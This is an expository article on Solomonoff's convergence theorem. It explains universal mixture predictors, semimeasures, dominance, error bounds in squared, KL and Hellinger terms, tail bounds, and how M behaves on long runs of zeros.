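# What Solomonoff's convergence theorem guarantees, and where it stops

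## What is a universal mixture predictor, and what does Solomonoff's theorem say?

Solomonoff's convergence theorem, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1978, is a result in algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. It concerns a method, called a universal mixture predictor, that forecasts each next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s without knowing the probabilistic rule that generates them. The method averages the forecasts of all the rules a computer could follow, giving more weight to simpler ones. If the true rule is computable, the squared difference between the method's probabilities and the true ones, summed over the infinite sequence, has a finite expected value. The forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities.

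### Sources and forecasts

A history is a finite string of bits, such as 0110, and a forecast is a pair of probabilities for the next bit. We can describe a source of bits by giving, for every finite string x, the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The function μ is a measure if it gives probability 1 to the empty string and if μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every x, since a sequence that begins with x must continue with either 0 or 1. It also gives the forecasts, since the probability that the next bit is 1, given the history x, is μ(1|x) = μ(x1)/μ(x).

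A fair coin is the measure that gives every string of length n the probability 2^(-n), so its forecast for the next bit is always 1/2. A coin that lands 1 with probability 3/4 gives the string 110 the probability 3/4 · 3/4 · 1/4 = 9/64. A fixed sequence such as 010101… is also a measure, though a degenerate one. It gives probability 1 to each initial segment of that sequence and 0 to every other string, so it forecasts each bit with certainty. A source can also be partly deterministic and partly random. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) describes a sequence of decimal digits in which every other term is the next digit of π and the terms between are independent random digits.

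All of these are computable measures, meaning that an algorithm can calculate μ(x) for any string x to any required precision. The probability of the next bit may depend on the entire past in any way a program can compute, so the bits need not be independent and the rule that generates them may change over time.

### A mixture of three coins

Suppose the source is a coin, and all anyone knows is that its probability of landing 1 is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. A Bayesian puts a weight on each possibility, say 1/3, and takes the weighted average of the three measures:

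ξ(x) = ⅓ μ₁(x) + ⅓ μ₂(x) + ⅓ μ₃(x).

This average is itself a measure, so it yields forecasts by the same division as before. Its first forecast for a 1 is (1/4 + 1/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.5. If the first bit is a 1, Bayes's rule multiplies each coin's weight by the probability that coin gave to a 1, then rescales, so the weights become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The next forecast is 1/6 · 1/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 14/24, or about 0.583. The ratio ξ(11)/ξ(1) gives the same number without a separate reweighting step. After ten 1s, the third coin has 98 per cent of the weight and the forecast is 0.746.

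The sum contains the term ⅓ μ₃(x), and the other two terms cannot be negative, so ξ(x) is at least one third of μ₃(x) for every string x. The same holds for the other two coins. Most of what follows depends on this property, which is called dominance. In general, a predictor M *dominates* ν if there is a constant w > 0, independent of x, such that M(x) ≥ w · ν(x) for every string x. Even on a string of a million bits, the mixture's probability is at least a third of the true coin's, although both are tiny. Each probability is the product of a million successive forecasts, so the mixture can't have forecast much worse than the true coin very often.

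The guarantee holds only if the real coin is on the list. If the real coin has bias 0.6, the weight concentrates on the fair coin, which fits such data better than either of the others, and the forecast settles near 0.5. The forecast stays wrong by about 0.1, so the sum of the squared errors grows without limit.

### From three coins to every computable source

The list can be extended to include every computable measure, because each one has a program and programs are finite strings. If every measure on this infinite list gets a positive weight, and the weights total at most 1, the mixture dominates all of them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, starts from this mixture and notes that it already converges to the right forecasts for every computable measure. However, no algorithm can compute the mixture.

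No algorithm can compute the mixture's forecasts. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Suppose some algorithm did compute the forecasts. We could then use it to build an infinite sequence one bit at a time, starting from the empty history and always choosing a next bit with forecast probability at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, so the measure that puts all its probability on it is one of the measures in the mixture. The mixture's forecasts should therefore approach certainty about each coming bit, which contradicts the fact that we chose every bit to have probability at most 1/2.

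This happens because no algorithm can write out the list, even though the list exists. A program meant to compute a measure may run forever on some string, and no general method identifies the programs that do. Leonid Levin, then a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, got around this by including the defective programs and weakening the definition of a measure until they qualified.

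A *semimeasure* is like a measure except that ν(x0) + ν(x1) may be less than ν(x), and the empty string may have probability below 1. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2020) interprets a semimeasure as a random process that prints bits one after another and may hang. The difference ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1) is the probability that the process prints x and then nothing more. For example, if a process hangs with probability 1/10 before each bit and otherwise tosses a fair coin, 0 and 1 each have a next-bit probability of 0.45.

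Semimeasures also call for a weaker notion of computability. A semimeasure ν is *lower semicomputable* (many papers say "enumerable") if an algorithm can produce increasing approximations that converge to each value ν(x). The algorithm need not indicate how close it has come. For a process that can hang, we can't expect more than this in general. We can run the process on more and more of its possible random inputs and add up the probability of those that have produced x so far, but a run that has printed nothing yet may still print x later.

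With both definitions relaxed, an algorithm can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions. It goes through all programs and cuts back any output that would break the semimeasure inequalities, which leaves valid semimeasures unchanged and turns everything else into a semimeasure. With suitable weights, the weighted sum of the listed semimeasures is also lower semicomputable, so the mixture belongs to the class it mixes over. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures to see which contain an element that dominates all of another class. Among them, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest class that any predictor computable in even the weakest sense can dominate.

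Semimeasures are therefore needed to get a universal mixture that an algorithm can approximate, but convergence alone does not require them. Gács and Vitányi (2011) point out in their obituary of Solomonoff, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, that the proof uses only dominance, so it carries over to any countable family of measures.

### The weights and K(μ)

Any positive weights would give dominance, but the usual choice ties them to simplicity. Fix a reference machine, a universal computer that can run every program, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on it. (For a semimeasure that is only lower semicomputable, the program produces the approximations.) The universal mixture gives ν the weight 2^(-K(ν)):

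ξ(x) = Σ 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

The exponent comes from the probability of writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of length k turns up with probability 2^(-k), so each additional bit halves the weight. Programs are self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of another. No two programs can therefore turn up in the same run of tosses, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. The hypothesis that the data come from a fair coin takes only a few instructions, so it gets a comparatively large weight. A coin whose bias is a binary fraction with a thousand patternless digits needs a program that contains those digits, so its weight is around 2^(-1000). That weight is tiny, but dominance requires only that it be positive and fixed in advance.

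Solomonoff's better-known construction does not use the list. It uses a universal machine that reads an input tape of fair coin tosses and prints output it cannot erase. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. This equals the sum of 2^(-length of p) over all programs p that make the machine print output beginning with x, but would not do so without their last bit. The last-bit condition prevents double counting. Shorter programs contribute more, but every program consistent with the history contributes something.

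Levin showed that this M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, again with a constant of 2^(-K(ν)), up to a factor that depends on the reference machine but not on ν. Sterkenburg reports that the semimeasures produced by feeding coin tosses to universal machines are exactly those produced by mixtures with computable weights.

A *universal semimeasure*, written M, is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates every other lower semicomputable semimeasure. It is called a *universal mixture* when it is written as a weighted sum. There are infinitely many, one for each reference machine or choice of weights. Any two dominate each other, so the probabilities they assign to a string differ by at most a constant factor. Their predictions for the next bit after a particular history can still differ considerably.

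Every M leaks probability, because some programs print x and then run on in silence. Its forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Solomonoff disliked this, and he preferred to rescale. In Solomonoff, *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, the normalised version M′ starts at 1 for the empty string and divides each step's probability in proportion:

M′(x0) = M′(x) · M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), and likewise for x1.

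In the example of the process that hangs, 0.45 and 0.45 become 0.5 and 0.5. Rescaling can only raise the probability of a string, so normalised M keeps dominance, but it loses lower semicomputability. Gács and Vitányi recall that Solomonoff had a long technical argument about this with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay, who proved around 1992 that any normalisation distorts the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than a constant factor. Solomonoff replied in 2008. According to the summary in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, the probability M leaks at each step, summed along data from a computable source, has an expected total of at most K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the source. On such data the leak dwindles, so M and normalised M make nearly the same forecasts in the long run, though the choice between them does affect the constants.

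### From 1964 to the theorem

The idea is much older than the proof. Solomonoff circulated a first report in 1960 and published a long two-part paper four years later. The abstract of the first part, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), mentions several models of induction, including a Bayesian one whose prior probabilities depend on the lengths of the inputs a universal machine needs to print a sequence. It also states that "few rigorous results are presented". The formulas of that period contained sums that did not converge, and Solomonoff patched the formulas case by case.

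Levin's framework, published in 1970 in a survey written with Alexander Zvonkin, removed the difficulty. Kolmogorov had told Levin about Solomonoff's work, and Levin struggled with its informality. He arrived at the universal semimeasure while looking for a setting for complexity and randomness, not while trying to repair Solomonoff's theory. In 1978 Solomonoff used the semimeasure's dominance property to prove the convergence theorem.

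For a computable measure μ and binary sequences, it states that

Σₜ Σₓ μ(x) · (M(0|x) − μ(0|x))² ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2 + c,

where t runs over the times 1, 2, 3, … and x over all strings of length t − 1, the possible histories just before time t. The inner sum is the expected squared prediction error at time t, with each history counted according to its probability under the true source. The outer sum adds these expectations over all of time. The constant c depends on the reference machine and not on μ. This is the form in Hutter's paper. Milovanov adds that the total is finite for the forecasts of 1 as well, which for a semimeasure is a separate fact, since M(1|x) is not simply 1 minus M(0|x).

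Later papers, including Hutter's, credit the bound for unnormalised M to Solomonoff's 1978 article. But Solomonoff himself later stated the theorem for normalised M and credited Peter Gács with the unnormalised version, which has a larger constant.

As x runs through longer and longer initial segments of the data, M(b|x) − μ(b|x) tends to 0 for both values of b, almost surely (with μ-probability 1). This follows because, by the theorem, the total of the squared errors along an infinite sequence has a finite average under μ. A nonnegative quantity with a finite average is finite with probability 1, so the total is finite almost surely, and the squared errors must then shrink to 0.

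For a computable sequence without any randomness, this means that M's probability for the correct next bit tends to 1. The theorem extends to any finite alphabet, so it also covers Gács's example, which interleaves the digits of π with random digits. There, M's probabilities approach 1/10 for each digit at the random places and 1 for the correct digit at the others. These forecasts require no advance information that the sequence has two interleaved parts or that one of them is π.

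Gács also proved a version for ratios: M(b|x)/μ(b|x) tends to 1 almost surely when b is the bit that actually comes next. This is a stronger requirement when the true probability is small. If μ gives a bit a probability of one in a million and M gives it two in a million, the difference is negligible but the ratio is 2. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* says that Solomonoff's bound is too weak to yield convergence with probability 1. This is true for ratios, but the two steps above do derive it from the bound for differences. The proof for ratios follows the quotient M(x)/μ(x) as the history x grows. Almost surely the quotient converges to a finite limit, which dominance keeps above 0. Each new bit b multiplies the quotient by M(b|x)/μ(b|x), so this factor must approach 1. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random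 Sequences*, later derived both kinds of convergence from a single inequality.

The theorem requires μ to be computable, and Gács and Vitányi remark that there is no bound at all without this. That raises the question of how much of the world the theorem covers, and what happens when a source is only partly lawful. The bound is also an average over all the sequences μ might have produced. For a single run of data, the theorem guarantees convergence only with probability 1. The exceptions have total probability 0, but for some choices of M they include sequences that pass every effective test of randomness for μ. Finally, the convergence is only along the history that actually occurs. M's forecasts may be far from μ's after a string that the data didn't begin with, and this adds nothing to the errors on the actual data.

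## Why is the total error finite, and how large can it be?

The three-coin mixture gives every string at least a third of the probability that the true coin gives it. If the mixture gave each bit 1 per cent less probability than the true coin does, its probability for the whole string would fall below that third after 110 bits. Such shortfalls must therefore become rare or small, and Solomonoff's proof quantifies how rare and how small.

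### A cap on regret

A forecaster's log loss at one step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came next. A forecast of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs ln 2 (about 0.69) and 1/1000 costs 6.9. Since the probability of a string is the product of the forecasts along it, M's total log loss on a string x is −ln M(x). Its regret against μ is the difference between the two totals:

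−ln M(x) + ln μ(x) = ln(μ(x)/M(x)).

By dominance, M(x) ≥ w · μ(x), so the regret is at most ln(1/w). The bound holds for every string, including those μ would almost never produce.

For the three coins, the cap is ln 3, about 1.10. Suppose the true coin lands 1 with probability 3/4. If the first ten tosses are all 1s, the mixture's regret is 1.08, just under the cap. If the first toss is a 0, the regret is −0.69, because the mixture assigned that 0 a probability of 1/2 and the true coin assigned it only 1/4. M can assign some strings a much higher probability than μ does, which makes the regret strongly negative, but the regret never exceeds ln(1/w).

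With the weight w = 2^(-K(μ)), the cap is K(μ) ln 2, or K(μ) bits with base-2 logarithms. Log loss in bits is, up to rounding, the length of a compressed file. Someone who compresses data with M's forecasts therefore needs at most about K(μ) bits more than someone who knows μ, which is the number of bits needed to send the shortest program for μ along with the data.

### From regret to squared error

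Now let μ generate the data. M's expected regret over the first n bits is

Dₙ = Σ μ(x) ln(μ(x)/M(x)), summed over all strings x of length n.

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of M from μ on strings of length n. It is never negative, because no forecaster outperforms the true source on average, and it is at most ln(1/w) for every n, because of the cap on regret.

The next step is to divide Dₙ among the individual forecasts. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the regret on a string is the sum of ln(μ(b|x)/M(b|x)) over its successive bits b, where x is the history before b. Hold one history fixed and average its term over the two possible next bits:

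d(x) = μ(0|x) ln(μ(0|x)/M(0|x)) + μ(1|x) ln(μ(1|x)/M(1|x)).

This is also a KL divergence, but between two forecasts for one bit. If we average d(x) over the histories of each length and add the averages for lengths 0 to n − 1, we get exactly Dₙ. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) prove this by induction on n in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, for any countable alphabet. Since d(x) is never negative, the total never decreases as n grows. It also never exceeds ln(1/w), so the infinite sum converges.

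Pinsker's inequality bounds each squared error in terms of the divergence. For a single bit with true probability p and forecast q, the divergence is at least 2(p − q)². For fixed p, the divergence minus 2(p − q)² is a function of q with slope (q − p) · (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative, so the function never rises while q is below p and never falls while q is above p. Its minimum is therefore at q = p, where it equals 0. The bound is close in the three-coin example, where the first forecast is 1/2 and the true probability is 3/4. There the divergence is 0.131 and 2(p − q)² is 0.125.

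Twice the expected total of squared errors is thus at most ln(1/w), so the expected total is at most ½ ln(1/w). With w = 2^(-K(μ)), this equals ½ K(μ) ln 2, which is the theorem's bound.

Pinsker's inequality applies to forecasts that add up to 1, but M's add up to less. To bound the errors in the forecasts for 0, Milovanov assigns all the missing probability to the bit 1. This turns M into a measure without changing the forecasts for 0. No string loses probability, so the measure still dominates μ with the same w. To bound the errors in the forecasts for 1, Milovanov assigns the missing probability to the bit 0 instead.

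The argument uses only one property of M, dominance, and it still gives a bound if dominance weakens as the data grow. Solomonoff states a version that replaces the constant w with a factor a(n), which depends on the string's length n, and the bound becomes −½ ln a(n). A uniform average over all coin biases between 0 and 1 needs this version because no single bias has positive weight. Since n tosses determine the bias to within about 1/√n, the biases that close to the true one have a combined weight of roughly 1/√n. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the resulting bound on the divergence, which grows like ½ ln n, so the bound on the total squared error grows like ¼ ln n. That term adds only about 3.5 between the first toss and the millionth.

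### How large the bound is

For three equally weighted coins, the total expected squared error is at most ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. If the true coin is the one that lands 1 with probability 3/4, the first forecast contributes 0.0625 and the second an expected 0.0486, together about a fifth of the bound.

For a universal mixture and a source with K(μ) = 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 50 ln 2, or about 34.7. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors over an infinite sequence is at most 3,466. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 347,000. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) states this bound for any threshold, but the bound does not determine when the errors occur.

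The figure of 100 bits depends on the reference machine. Suppose that on another machine the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits longer. The weight of μ shrinks by a factor of 2^1000, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of the weight, so it rises from 34.7 to about 381. The expected number of errors of 0.1 or more is then at most about 38,100. Hutter notes that changing the universal machine alters complexities by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This is because either machine can run a simulator of the other, and the constant is the length of the simulator. He considers it reasonably small for natural machines. But the theorem also applies to unnatural machines, and for any given source someone could design one on which K(μ) is as large as they like. The theorem therefore guarantees a finite total on every machine but gives no single bound that holds for all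 of them.

Solomonoff saw this dependence as useful. A researcher who expects certain concepts to matter can build short definitions of them into the machine, which shortens the programs for the likely sources and lowers the error bounds for those sources.

The dominance constant of the coin-tossing M contains a machine-dependent factor, and the constant c in the theorem allows for half the logarithm of that factor. A mixture with weights of exactly 2^(-K(ν)) does not need c. Normalising M raises its dominance constant, which lowers the bound by half the logarithm of the ratio of the new constant to the old.

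Hutter argues that different weights could not do much better. If a short program can approximate the weights from below, the weight of μ exceeds 2^(-K(μ)) by at most a constant factor, which improves the bound by at most an additive constant. He adds, by a counting argument, that a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable for most sources.

The theorem's cap on the total error could not be much lower, as a simple case shows. There are 2^k sequences that start with k arbitrary bits and continue with 0s forever, and each has a program of about k bits, plus a term of order log k. If someone picks one of these sequences by tossing a coin k times, no forecaster can give the correct bit an average probability above 1/2 during those k steps. The expected squared error is then at least 1/4 per step, or 0.25k in total, while the theorem's cap is about 0.35k.

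### Sequences without randomness

If μ puts all its probability on one computable sequence, the cap on regret gives a stronger result with a shorter proof. The correct bit always has probability 1 under μ, so M's error is 1 − q, where q is the probability M gives that bit. This error is at most −ln q, which is M's log loss on that bit, so the sum of the errors is at most M's total log loss. Since μ has no log loss on this sequence, M's total log loss equals its regret, which is at most ln(1/w).

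For a sequence with a k-bit program, the sum of the errors, without squaring, is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, as Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. For a 100-bit program, the sum is at most about 69.3 plus the constant.

The same bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose someone always guesses the bit to which M gives more probability. When a guess is wrong, M gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the log loss on that bit is at least ln 2. Since the total loss is at most 100 ln 2, there can be at most 100 wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs.

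Random sources have no such bound, because small errors add much less regret there. Suppose M's forecast is off by 0.01. If the next bit is certain, M gives it probability 0.99, and the regret is about 0.01. If the next bit is a fair coin toss, the expected regret is only about 0.0002, because the forecast is too low for one outcome and too high for the other, and the two effects nearly cancel. If total expected regret is limited to 69.3, M can make about 6,900 such errors on a deterministic source and about 346,500 on the coin.

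The sum of the errors can be infinite even when the sum of their squares is finite. If the error at time t were 1/t, the squares would add up to π²/6, or about 1.64, while the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … would grow without bound. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, bounds the sum of absolute errors over n steps by a quantity that grows like √n. For a 100-bit source and a million steps, the expected sum of the errors in the predicted probability of a 1 is at most about 5,900. The expected average error is therefore below 0.006, and the bound on it keeps falling as n grows.

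Forecast errors matter mostly because people base decisions on the forecasts, and the same paper also bounds the loss these errors add. Suppose each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1, depending on what comes next. One agent always minimises expected loss under the mixture, and another does so under μ. If the agent using μ has an expected total loss of L over n steps, the agent using the mixture has an expected total loss at most Dₙ + √(4LDₙ + Dₙ²) higher. For example, suppose the agents are guessing the next bit, and even the best guesser, the agent using μ, is wrong a quarter of the time. Over a million steps, that agent makes 250,000 mistakes on average. With a 100-bit source, the agent using the mixture makes at most about 8,400 more on average, an increase of 3.4 per cent, and this percentage tends to 0 as n grows.

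### Hellinger distance and the chance of a bad run

Squared error is a poor measure of errors about rare events. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million bit whose probability M doubles, the squared difference is only 10^(-12). The squared Hellinger distance compares square roots instead:

h = (√M(0|x) − √μ(0|x))² + (√M(1|x) − √μ(1|x))².

In the example, the rare bit contributes about 1.7 · 10^(-7), roughly 170,000 times as much as before. But h never exceeds the KL divergence, so the expected total of h is also at most ln(1/w). Li and Teng (2026) also use this inequality in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a study of predictors that only approximate a mixture.

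The Hellinger total controls ratios because the average of (√(M(b|x)/μ(b|x)) − 1)² over the next bit b is at most h. Hutter and Muchnik use this to get convergence of both differences and ratios from one inequality. It also limits how often M can greatly overestimate the probability of the bit that occurs. Whenever M's probability for that bit is at least twice the true one, the squared term is at least (√2 − 1)², or about 0.17. For a 100-bit source, the expected number of such times is at most 404.

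So far the bounds concern averages over everything μ might produce. An average of at most 69.3 could, on its own, conceal a considerable chance of a much larger total. Markov's inequality, which uses only the average, allows a total of 79.3 or more with a probability of up to 87 per cent. Hutter and Muchnik show that the true probability is far smaller. If H is the sum of h along the sequence, then

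the probability that H ≥ ln(1/w) + c is at most e^(-c/2).

For c = 10 this is 0.7 per cent, and for c = 20 it is below one in 20,000.

Their proof brings in a third predictor R, a device of the mathematician Vladimir Vovk from 1987. After each history, R's forecasts are proportional to the geometric means of the forecasts of μ and M. The two geometric means add up to at most 1 − h/2, so to obtain forecasts that add up to 1, R has to scale them up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − h/2), which is at least e^(h/2). Multiplying along a string x gives

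R(x) ≥ √(μ(x)M(x)) · e^(H/2) ≥ √w · μ(x) · e^(H/2),

where the last step uses dominance and H is the sum of h along x. R's probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to 1. The average of e^(H/2) under μ is therefore at most 1/√w. If H reached ln(1/w) + c with probability above e^(-c/2), those sequences alone would push the average over that limit.

The factor of 1/2 in the exponent is the best possible, because with any larger factor the average can be infinite for M and some computable μ. Lattimore and colleagues also describe the tail bound as essentially unimprovable. The tail bound also applies to squared errors, because (M(0|x) − μ(0|x))² is at most h when the leaked probability is assigned to the symbol 1. For a 100-bit source, the total squared error reaches 79.3 in at most 0.7 per cent of runs.

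The sum of KL divergences has a heavier tail than the Hellinger sum. For a 100-bit source and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the Hellinger sum stays below 78.5, while the bound that Lattimore and colleagues prove for the KL sum is about 1,300. They also show that this difference is largely real, using a mixture of two hypotheses, a fair coin and a source that prints only 1s. Suppose that the two have equal weights, that the coin is the true source, and that it lands 1 twenty times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million. The mixture then gives a 0 on the next toss a probability of less than one in a million, when the true probability is one half. Each further 1 in the run adds about 0.35 to the one-step KL divergence, so the KL sum grows with the square of the run's length. The one-step Hellinger distance cannot exceed 2, and here it levels off near 0.59. After the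 twenty 1s, including the forecast for the next toss, the KL sum is about 67 and the Hellinger sum is about 10.

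## What does the theorem say about a single run, and about when errors occur?

Most of the bounds so far apply to averages over every sequence a source might print. Someone who uses M sees only one sequence, and wants to know whether the forecasts on it will become accurate, and by when. Solomonoff's theorem makes it nearly certain that they will, but gives almost no information about when.

### From averages to single runs

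The total squared error has a finite average, so it is finite almost surely, as the first section explained, and on any run where it is finite, the error tends to 0. But a total that is finite on every run can still have an infinite average. Suppose a forecaster of a fair coin waits for the first 1. If it comes on toss k, the forecaster assigns probability 0.6 to a 1 for the next 2^k tosses, and the correct 0.5 at all other times. The total is then 0.01 · 2^k, and this happens with probability 2^(-k), so each value of k adds 0.01 to the average. The error can also tend to 0 on every run without the total being finite. If another forecaster assigns probability 1/2 + 1/(2√t) to a 1 at time t, the squared error is 1/(4t), and these squares have an infinite sum.

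Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable for μ if its forecasts converge to μ's with probability 1, which is the weakest of these properties. Hutter calls the strongest one, a finite expected sum of squares, convergence in mean sum.

The sum matters here because forecasts can fail to converge on every run even when the average error at time t tends to 0. For example, time can be divided into blocks, with block k running from time 2^k to time 2^(k+1) − 1, and each of the block's 2^k times can be matched with a different string of k bits. A forecaster of a fair coin might err by 0.1 only when the string for the current time matches the first k tosses. The chance of an error at any given time in block k is then 2^(-k), which tends to 0. Yet every run contains one error in every block, so the forecasts never converge.

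By the tail bound, M makes fewer than 7,930 errors of 0.1 or more in at least 99.3 per cent of runs from a 100-bit source.

### Which runs are the exceptions?

A result that holds "almost surely" is true on a set of points with probability 1, but the theorem often leaves it unclear which points belong to that set and which are exceptions. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, trace this complaint to the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who made it in 1916.

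With a fair coin, every particular infinite sequence has probability 0, so the theorem doesn't rule out failure on whichever sequence occurs. If the source is deterministic, its one sequence has probability 1, so it can't be an exception.

One simple exception is a fair coin that lands 1 for ever. M's forecast for a 1 tends to 1 while the true probability stays at 1/2, so the error tends to 1/2. The error has the same limit on every other computable sequence the coin might produce. This is hardly a defect in M, since anyone who watched a coin land 1 a million times in a row would stop believing that it was fair. M's regret on this sequence is far below zero. Exceptions matter more when the sequence passes every effective test of randomness, and Hutter and Muchnik prove that at least some universal semimeasures have such exceptions.

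The exceptional set may vary with M, but there are only countably many universal semimeasures, because each has a program that approximates it. The set of sequences on which at least one of them fails therefore still has probability 0.

### After a long run of zeros

A bound on the total error does not determine when the errors occur. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one that the source prints only 0s and one that it prints N 0s and then only 1s. If the second is true, both hypotheses predict the first N bits correctly, so the weights stay equal and the mixture gives each 0 probability 1. At the next step it gives the correct bit probability 1/2, and after that it makes no errors. The total squared error in the probability it gives to a 1 is therefore 1/4, whatever the value of N.

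M's errors don't shrink steadily, even on a sequence of all 0s. If they did, the finite total of their squares would force the error at time t to shrink faster than 1/√t, as Hutter notes. This is because the error would be no larger than any of the roughly t/2 errors before it, back to time t/2, and the squares of those errors add up to something that tends to 0.

Let K(n) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number n and halts. Hutter proves that, after n zeros, the probability M assigns to a 1 coming next is 2^(-K(n)), up to a constant factor.

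The lower bound comes from adding instructions to the shortest program for n so that it prints n zeros and then a 1. The new program has K(n) + c bits for some fixed c, so M assigns a probability of at least 2^(-K(n)-c) to n zeros followed by a 1. Dividing by the probability of the n zeros, which is at most 1, gives the conditional probability of the 1, so that is also at least 2^(-K(n)-c).

The upper bound uses the fact that none of the strings 1, 01, 001, … is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. An algorithm can also approximate these probabilities from below. Any probabilities on the whole numbers with these two properties are at most a constant times 2^(-K(n)), just as any semimeasure on strings that can be approximated from below is at most a constant times M. M's probability for n zeros stays above a fixed positive number, because a short program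 prints 0s for ever, so dividing by it changes the bound by at most a constant factor.

Most numbers near a million have no description much shorter than their 20 binary digits, so after that many zeros the probability M gives to a 1 is roughly one in a million, or less. But 2^20 (1,048,576) has a shorter description, because a program needs only the number 20 and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. M therefore gives a 1 more probability after 2^20 zeros than after a typical number nearby. The unknown constant factor could hide the difference at 2^20, but not at large powers of 2. After 2^k zeros the probability of a 1 is at least of order 1/k², while for most numbers of similar size it is at most of order 2^(-k). For k = 100, ignoring constants, the probability is at least one in 10,000 after 2^k zeros and less than one in 10^30 after most numbers of similar size.

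Hutter admits that this looks odd but argues that it isn't absurd, because real events do fall on simply described dates. For example, people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of 2. He adds that a forecaster often doesn't know when a sequence began, and averaging over possible starting points would flatten the peaks. That is a fair point about ravens and sunrises, but in the theorem M always has the complete history, so the peaks remain.

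Laplace's rule of succession, which comes from averaging uniformly over all coin biases, has no such peaks. After n zeros, it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next bit is a 1. Laplace believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so the rule gave a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that it would not rise the next day.

Over the first million zeros, Laplace's probabilities for a 1 add up to about 13.4, and the sum grows without limit. M's probabilities for a 1 have a finite sum, at most about 6.9 if a ten-bit program prints 0s forever. Squared errors don't show this difference, because Laplace's also have a finite sum, about 0.64.

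The difference matters for forecasts about the whole future. After n zeros, Laplace's rule gives k further zeros a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This tends to 0 as k grows, so the rule gives probability 0 to the zeros continuing for ever, however large n is. Under M, as Bauwens and Kuznetsov show, the probability that they continue for ever tends to 1 as n grows. This is because M's probability for n zeros falls towards a positive limit, and the probability of continuing for ever is that limit divided by M's probability for n zeros.

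A predictor doesn't need to be a universal mixture to have this advantage over Laplace. Hutter also considers one that puts half its weight on the hypothesis that the run never breaks and the other half on Laplace's average. After n zeros, it gives a 1 probability 1/(n + 2)², which has a finite sum and no peaks. But its extra weight helps only with constant sequences, whereas M gives some weight to every computable sequence.

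*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that on any computable sequence, M's error at time t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of times. This follows because the errors have a finite sum. Between times s and T, each error of at least 1/t is also at least 1/T, so the number of such errors is at most T times the sum of all errors after s. That sum approaches zero as s grows. On the all-zeros sequence, the exceptional times include the large powers of 2, where M's error is far above Laplace's.

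If M is not normalised, its error also peaks at numbers with no short description. Its error in forecasting a 0 then includes the probability it assigns to programs that print the zeros so far and nothing more. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, construct such a program from any number n. After printing n zeros, the program prints a further zero at position t only once it has found a description of t shorter than log₂ t bits. It stops printing at the first t with no such description, which comes before 4n. The program is only a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program for n, so it adds an error of at least order 2^(-K(n)) at that t, even though t is hard to describe.

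### The last large error

For each error level, there is a time after which M's error on the all-zeros sequence stays below that level for good. Huttegger and colleagues call a function that gives such a time for every level a rate of convergence. They study when computable rates exist for a Bayesian's estimates of a fixed quantity. M has no computable rate even on the all-zeros sequence.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could compute, for each whole number k, a number r(k) such that M's probability for a 1 stays below 2^(-k) from the r(k)-th zero onward. Then k and the algorithm together describe r(k) in at most about 2 log₂ k bits plus a constant. M's probability for a 1 after r(k) zeros is therefore at least of order 1/k². For large k this is far more than 2^(-k), which contradicts the assumption.

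This rules out a single method that works for all levels. For one fixed level, such as 0.01, some number is a correct deadline, and a trivial program prints it. But no general method can find such a number, even for someone who knows that the sequence is all 0s.

Let m(t) be the smallest value of K(n) among all n ≥ t. After time t, the largest probability that M will still give to a 1 is of order 2^(-m(t)). Leike and Hutter note that m grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. The largest error still to come therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable function that decreases to 0. They also note that the inverse of m is a version of the busy beaver function, which gives, for each k, the largest number that a program of at most k bits can print before halting. For example, a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below, has a very short program, so M still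 gives a 1 a comparatively large probability after that many zeros.

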